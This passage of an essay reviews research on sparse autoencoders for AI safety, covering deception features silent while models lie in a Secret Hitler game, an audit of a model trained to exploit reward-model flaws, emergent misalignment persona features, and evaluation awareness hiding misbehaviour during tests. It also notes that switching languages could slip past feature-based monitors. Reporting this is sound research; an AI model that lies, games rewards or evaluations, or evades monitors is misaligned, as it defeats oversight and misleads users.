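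A feature can also fail when the text changes language. One feature labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the curve of 0.99. On French translations the figure fell to 0.64, and the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase. Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature did respond in several languages, so features differ in whether they work across languages, and an English label doesn't show which ones do. If a safety monitor relied on a feature like the living room one, a user might evade it by switching languages.

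Another feature picked out text about Italy with an area under the curve of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A wrong label like this can hide a good feature from anyone who selects features by label, but it doesn't affect a probe, which selects features by their activations.

### When a model lies and its deception features stay silent

Choosing features by their labels would matter most for deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret factions. In the prompt, they cast a model as a hidden leader late in the game and instructed it to play ruthlessly to win. The prompt also had the other players demand to know the model's faction, when an honest answer would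 probably lose the game.

All 38 models in the study lied at least once. The researchers then examined Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for those models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features expected to be active, only the one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably so.

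They also steered more than 100 features with deception-related labels in Llama 3.3 70B, using a tool from the company Goodfire. The model kept lying about its faction even with these features at their lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control at least some topics. This makes it less likely that the failure was purely technical.

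The labels may describe text *about* deception. A player who lies by claiming to be a Liberal uses the same words as a player who is one. To detect the lie, a feature would have to respond to the mismatch between the claim and the role the model has been given, and passages about scandals and betrayals would give an explainer no basis for a label describing that mismatch. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels are wrong or the model produces lies through many features at once.

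The evidence from DeLeeuw and colleagues is thin, and they call their results preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and don't report how often each feature missed a lie. Bluffing in a game when instructed to may also differ from deceiving a user. Their result doesn't contradict the forgotten-word case, because Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for honesty, while DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted features for deception, in a different model and on a scale that can't be converted into multiples of the maximum activation.

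A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues looked more favourable. They gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and found that SAE activations, taken together and without their labels, separated cases where it traded from cases where it refused. But the features that differed most had labels about securities regulation, trade execution and quantities in structured data. Those features could reflect whether a reply makes a trade rather than whether it is dishonest.

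Linear probes are a serious alternative to SAE probes for detecting deception, as they are for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone first has to know what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the disappointing results all come from tasks with known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought of. The question marks in the DeepMind data are a small example. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that the same discoveries can sometimes be made with other methods. An SAE feature led them to mistakes in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they later found the same kind of mistakes using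 an ordinary classifier.

To test discovery on a safety problem, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked researchers to find it. Anthropic first taught the model about flaws in reward models, which grade a language model's replies during training, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of those flaws. The model then did whatever it had been told reward models would rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained, and three found the objective.

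The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The other three also had the model's weights and training data, which let them use SAEs. They also searched the data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, so their success shows that auditors can find a hidden objective with a set of methods that includes SAEs, but it doesn't show that SAEs were necessary. In one respect, imperfect labels are better suited to auditing than to monitoring, because an auditor can treat a label as a lead and follow it up by other means. Anthropic had planted the objective, so the organisers could check each team's answer without relying on any label.

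A planted objective might be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a single model can't show how general the result is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a replica of the model and its training data so that others can test auditing methods on it. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates them with different tools, including SAEs and methods that only vary the prompts, and its success with each tool measures how much that tool helps. The original audit could not isolate the contribution of SAEs because the successful teams combined several methods.

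### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's work on *emergent misalignment* provides the best evidence that individual SAE features can help explain a safety problem. Emergent misalignment is a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains only insecure code, or only bad advice about cars, the model may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

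To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. For each feature *i*, they compared its average activation before and after fine-tuning, on the same set *E* of 44 test prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{mean}_{E}\left(f_i^{\text{after}}\right) - \mathrm{mean}_{E}\left(f_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

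They then narrowed down the features in four steps:

1. Rank the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of them, by adding the feature's direction at every token, and see which ones produce malicious answers.
3. Adjust the strength for each of the most promising features so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.
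4. Work out what those ten represent, from the text that activates them most, from automated labels, and from the tokens that each feature would most directly promote.

Wang and colleagues reversed the usual procedure. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for features on a topic, guided by labels, and then tested a few by steering. Wang and colleagues first chose features by their effect on the model's behaviour and then interpreted them, so a wrong label would not undermine the finding that the features affect misalignment.

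The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which Wang and colleagues labelled "toxic persona", ranked only tenth by increase in activation. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The second result is a partly independent test, because they had selected the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment, not to remove it. The steering results are weaker evidence for the exact label, since "villain" or "criminal" might also fit the malicious answers.

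The feature also worked as a detector. It was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and its average increase in activation separated these models from the well-behaved ones, sometimes before their answers to the test prompts showed any misalignment. The researchers suggest using such features as an early warning during training. However, they found a simple way to repair a model without an SAE. Training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

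The 990 candidates that Wang and colleagues set aside had weaker effects on misalignment, although their activations had also increased a lot. This is some evidence that other directions would not have had the same effect. A stricter control would use random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats such a control as mandatory and pairs its own interventions with random ones of matching dimension. It also extracts its persona directions before any fine-tuning, which helps to distinguish directions in the original model that lead to misalignment from those that merely describe a model after it has become misaligned.

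Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature in a well-behaved model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and steering could also return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of misaligned answers. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had these effects, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Templeton and colleagues had expected similar text to lie behind the safety-relevant features in Claude.

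## What researchers still disagree about

Most criticism of SAEs rests on tests of Pythia, Gemma, Llama and GPT-2, while the best-known claims concern Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of those closed models, which is also why Vetter and colleagues had to look for persona features in open models rather than in GPT-4o. Researchers disagree about whether results from open models carry over to closed ones, and about what they would mean if they did.

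### Tests on open models and Claude's features

Templeton and colleagues withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, for what they call safety and competitive reasons. They published a sample of the text that activates each feature they discuss, so outsiders can compare a feature's label with that sample. But outsiders would need access that Anthropic hasn't given to run new text through the model, retrain the SAE with another seed or ablate a feature. Anthropic itself did the most direct re-examination of the showcase features, in a July 2024 study that found three of them inactive on most of the relevant text.

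Some of the criticism should still apply to SAEs trained on Claude. The base-rate problem is a matter of arithmetic, and absorption follows from the activation penalty Anthropic used to train them. Instability between seeds may carry over less well, because it varies with the SAE's design and size.

The random-model results are harder to extrapolate. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but it was narrower in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the gap keeps narrowing with size, an average score would be even less informative about a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet presumably is, though this extrapolation is a guess based on one family of models. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure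 in trained models than in random ones.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a better argument than automated interpretation scores that Claude's dictionaries contain something learned. It responded to the bridge's English name, its Chinese name, and a photograph of it, which a random network has no way to connect. This argument covers only features that someone has checked in this way, a tiny part of the millions in the dictionaries.

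*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes some evidence on steering from a later Claude model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. A direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and SAEs did not beat it. This is one concept in one model, reported by another company, but it agrees with what *AxBench* found in Gemma. The DeepMind researchers write that a year earlier they would have expected SAEs to make such a task easier.

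### Faulty features or faulty metrics

When a random baseline scores about as well as the trained version, the problem may be in the features or in the metric. Both teams that ran such baselines now mostly attribute the result to the metric. Heap and colleagues changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and they accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also allow that an SAE might describe a random network correctly, since such a network does compute something, however simple. Korznikov and colleagues first concluded in their abstract that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, but they now write that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful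 features".

This is a fair reading of the matched scores. But anyone who defends features by faulting the metric can't also cite the high average scores as evidence, and has to rely on tests of individual features, such as those for code errors and addition.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found another fault in the averages. Researchers usually draw features at random from the dictionary, so a feature that is active on every tenth token counts no more than one that is active once in a million. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each feature's score $s_i$ by $p_i$, how often the feature is active:

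$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose an SAE has 9,900 rare features whose labels score 0.9, and 100 features that are active 100 times as often and whose labels score 0.5. The average score is 0.90, but weighting features by how often they are active lowers it to 0.70. Although 99% of the features have good labels, about half of the activations come from features with poor ones.

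Smith and colleagues also tried a training penalty that discourages frequent features, but these features may not be defective. A commenter on their post objected that the features might jointly represent something with several dimensions, in which case they would naturally be active often and look uninterpretable at a glance. Breaking them up could then improve the scores while moving the SAE further from what the model does. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible.

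A stricter test could settle part of this dispute. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, proposes it as a personal view, though he is also the lead author of OpenAI's SAE paper. The test would work like this:

1. Write explanations of when the features are active.
2. Predict the activations from the explanations alone.
3. Put the predictions in place of the real activations while the language model runs.
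4. Measure how much worse the model performs.

Labels that are too broad would do damage by adding false activations. Labels that describe just the strongest activations would do damage only if the model uses the weak ones. The test would therefore measure whether the weak activations matter, which Aizi and Anthropic could only argue about.

Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can think of give every existing interpretability method a score of "precisely zero". He sees this as a reason to keep raising the standard, not to give up on full understanding. The zero scores also suggest that nobody has yet written labels good enough to replace the activations they describe.

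### The model's own units or a useful description

Nanda has become pessimistic about the idea that models have a true set of concepts which the right SAE would perfectly decipher. In a public conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, he called the idea "so hopeless", though he recalled that about a year earlier he had seen a decent chance that SAEs were "a really big deal". Smith and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their post that SAEs are far from finding such a set and that it is unclear whether one exists.

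Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, accepts much of this but thinks it matters less. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, he describes SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" that loosely connects the clusters to a model's mechanisms, and says he had always treated them that way. He argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He concedes that some people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and he thinks they should revise their views substantially.

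One reason to want the model's own units is that a merely convenient description may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A direction that tracks a concept in ordinary text could stop tracking it in a new kind of model or situation, and nobody would know why. Gao argues more generally that the better researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that finding the concepts a language model uses is the only way to fully understand how it thinks. He calls SAEs the best attempt so far, although he admits that they did not help his own research.

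A commenter on Gao's post replied that nobody can fully understand a model, because it contains more detail than one person could hold in mind. Explaining one behaviour at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could invalidate the explanation. Also, when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret.

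Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* raises a more basic objection, that SAEs are "missing the bigger picture". Researchers had hoped that each direction would be a single concept and that the strength of its activation would mean something like intensity or confidence. Some things a model represents may not have that form. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle:

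$$\mathbf{x} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{u} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **u** and **v** are directions at right angles, and θ is an angle that completes a full turn every 24 hours. An SAE with features for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. can reconstruct 9 a.m. exactly by activating the 6 a.m. and noon features at a strength of 0.71 each. A larger SAE might have a feature for every hour and activate only one. Both sets of labels would be accurate, but the model uses the angle, and neither SAE has a feature for it. Someone could discover that the hourly features form a circle by comparing their directions, but not from the labels alone.

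SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activations, which is another reason to doubt that their features are a complete set of units. DeepMind's team notes that larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error isn't just noise. The team sees no sign that the error is going away.

### What SAEs should have to beat

Features did better than neurons in Anthropic's first comparisons, but mostly did worse than probes and prompts when researchers later compared them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the later comparison tests SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Other methods have an advantage when someone wants to detect or steer towards a concept they can already name. A probe reads the original activations, which contain more information than the SAE's version of them, and a chat model has been extensively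 trained to follow prompts. In discovery, the researcher instead wants to know which concepts meet some condition, and an SAE supplies a long list of candidates to search.

Their evidence includes a method for generating hypotheses about collections of text, such as what makes people click on a news headline. Movva and others trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted the number of clicks and had a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Critics had asked for this kind of comparison with simpler methods. But it tests what an SAE can reveal about headlines, and provides little evidence about whether features are units that a language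 model uses.

Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on how its models produce their answers. One model wrote a couplet in which "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. For the sum of 36 and 59, they found two features that few people would have thought to train a probe for: one for a last digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and 50.

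As in the hidden-objective audit, an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work, because a researcher can label the data for the suggested concept directly and stop using the feature. Even a feature that misses half of the relevant headlines can suggest the right hypothesis. But checking afterwards catches only false leads, not concepts for which the SAE has no feature or whose feature was inactive. Missing those concepts is acceptable for a social scientist but not for an auditor who has to say that a model has no hidden objective.

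Peng and colleagues have softened their position on using SAEs to act on known concepts. Their paper's original title, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), included the advice to use SAEs "not to act on known concepts". In the version for a 2026 conference, they drop those words and accept that results on known concepts are increasingly positive, especially when cost matters. Some of these results come from choosing features by their effect on the output, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov did. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts, who advised *AxBench* researchers, mentions a reply to that benchmark whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering after all. DeepMind's team cites an exception in detection, where SAEs seemed better at recognising personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

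Marks disputes what the probing experiments test. He expects that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

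Another commenter defended SAEs by arguing that an SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the human concept in the test data. A probe trained on human labels would then score higher on the test, but the SAE feature might better predict what the model does. The commenter suggested testing this, for instance by comparing how well each predicts from part of a prompt whether the model will refuse. A probe could also learn from examples of refusals, so it isn't obvious which would do better.

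Marks doesn't think discovery is the main use either. He estimates that about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and he puts more weight on cases where someone knows what is wrong but has no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that relies on people's gender when it shouldn't. He and others used SAE features to remove that reliance without any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks says this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder tasks, though he still accepts the argument for it. A commenter doubted that people would often lack the data they need, since they could usually collect it with the same effort.

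Simpler methods also compete with SAEs for discovery. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit. Another participant in the discussion thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive upfront training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* matched its own SAE discoveries with simpler methods, but it doesn't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

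*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to judging interpretability methods by their performance. It argues that these methods have overhead that their competitors don't, so this standard favours methods that perform well over those that produce understanding. The researchers who ran the comparison on 113 datasets give a good answer in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A method that produced real understanding could still lose such a comparison, but without one, researchers who want a method to work can easily mistake an ordinary result for a success.

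### Changes in research priorities

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and announced in 2025 that it would lower their priority. Smith and colleagues write that the harmful-intent result alone would not have been enough for that decision. They also considered others' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the few clear successes were mostly in contrived settings. They speculate that the field had invested too much in SAEs. However, they don't call SAEs useless and could imagine returning to them if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries seemed to reduce absorption.

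When asked in the same public conversation whether his team had given up on SAEs, Nanda answered "Basically." In a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had become "a big convert to probes". According to the interview's summary, published under Wiblin's name, his view of interpretability as a whole also changed, from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He did not drop SAEs altogether. That summer he helped supervise *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which used them to compare collections of text, find correlations, group texts and retrieve them. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for these kinds of task.

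By December 2025, the team was advising interpretability researchers to choose a measurable task connected to safety and to try the simplest methods first. It concluded that it had learned little from improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, since nobody knew what a somewhat lower error made possible. It judged SAEs to be powerful for unsupervised discovery, but thought that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. The first commenter on the post objected that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. The team accepts that some researchers should work that way and says its members disagree about how many.

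Gao and others at OpenAI now train new models that have few internal connections, instead of decomposing the activations of finished models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the new models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The method doesn't yet explain existing models. Gao also admits that randomly chosen parts of the new models are much harder to interpret than the parts in the circuits his team isolated, so showcase examples can mislead here too.

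Anthropic still uses learned dictionaries but has changed what they do. Much of its later work uses *transcoders*, which take activations from one layer and construct the output of a later one, so that their features describe a step in the computation. It connects these features in *attribution graphs*, which show how strongly each feature influences others and the final answer. The rhyming and addition examples came from this work. Gao thinks this approach gives up some rigour in order to study the largest models, while DeepMind's team has found that transcoders have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs. Anthropic also still works on ordinary SAEs. In June 2026, it published preliminary work from its fellowship programme on SAEs that use averages over a whole turn of a conversation, and the introduction calls SAEs "a valuable tool".

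A month later, Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different approach, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens identifies representations that a model could put into words at a given point, whether or not it does. They report that a model can maintain these representations when instructed to, and that the representations carry intermediate steps of reasoning the model doesn't write out. The lens finds representations by their connection to possible output, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct activations from a few active features without considering output. The lens may therefore avoid some problems with labels that describe a feature's input but not its effect. But it covers less, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens finds to the small part of brain activity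 that people can consciously access.

Outsiders can try the new Jacobian lens more easily than they could check the features reported in 2024. Neuronpedia (2026) announced a version of the lens four days after Anthropic published its summary, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither lets anyone repeat the experiments on Claude.
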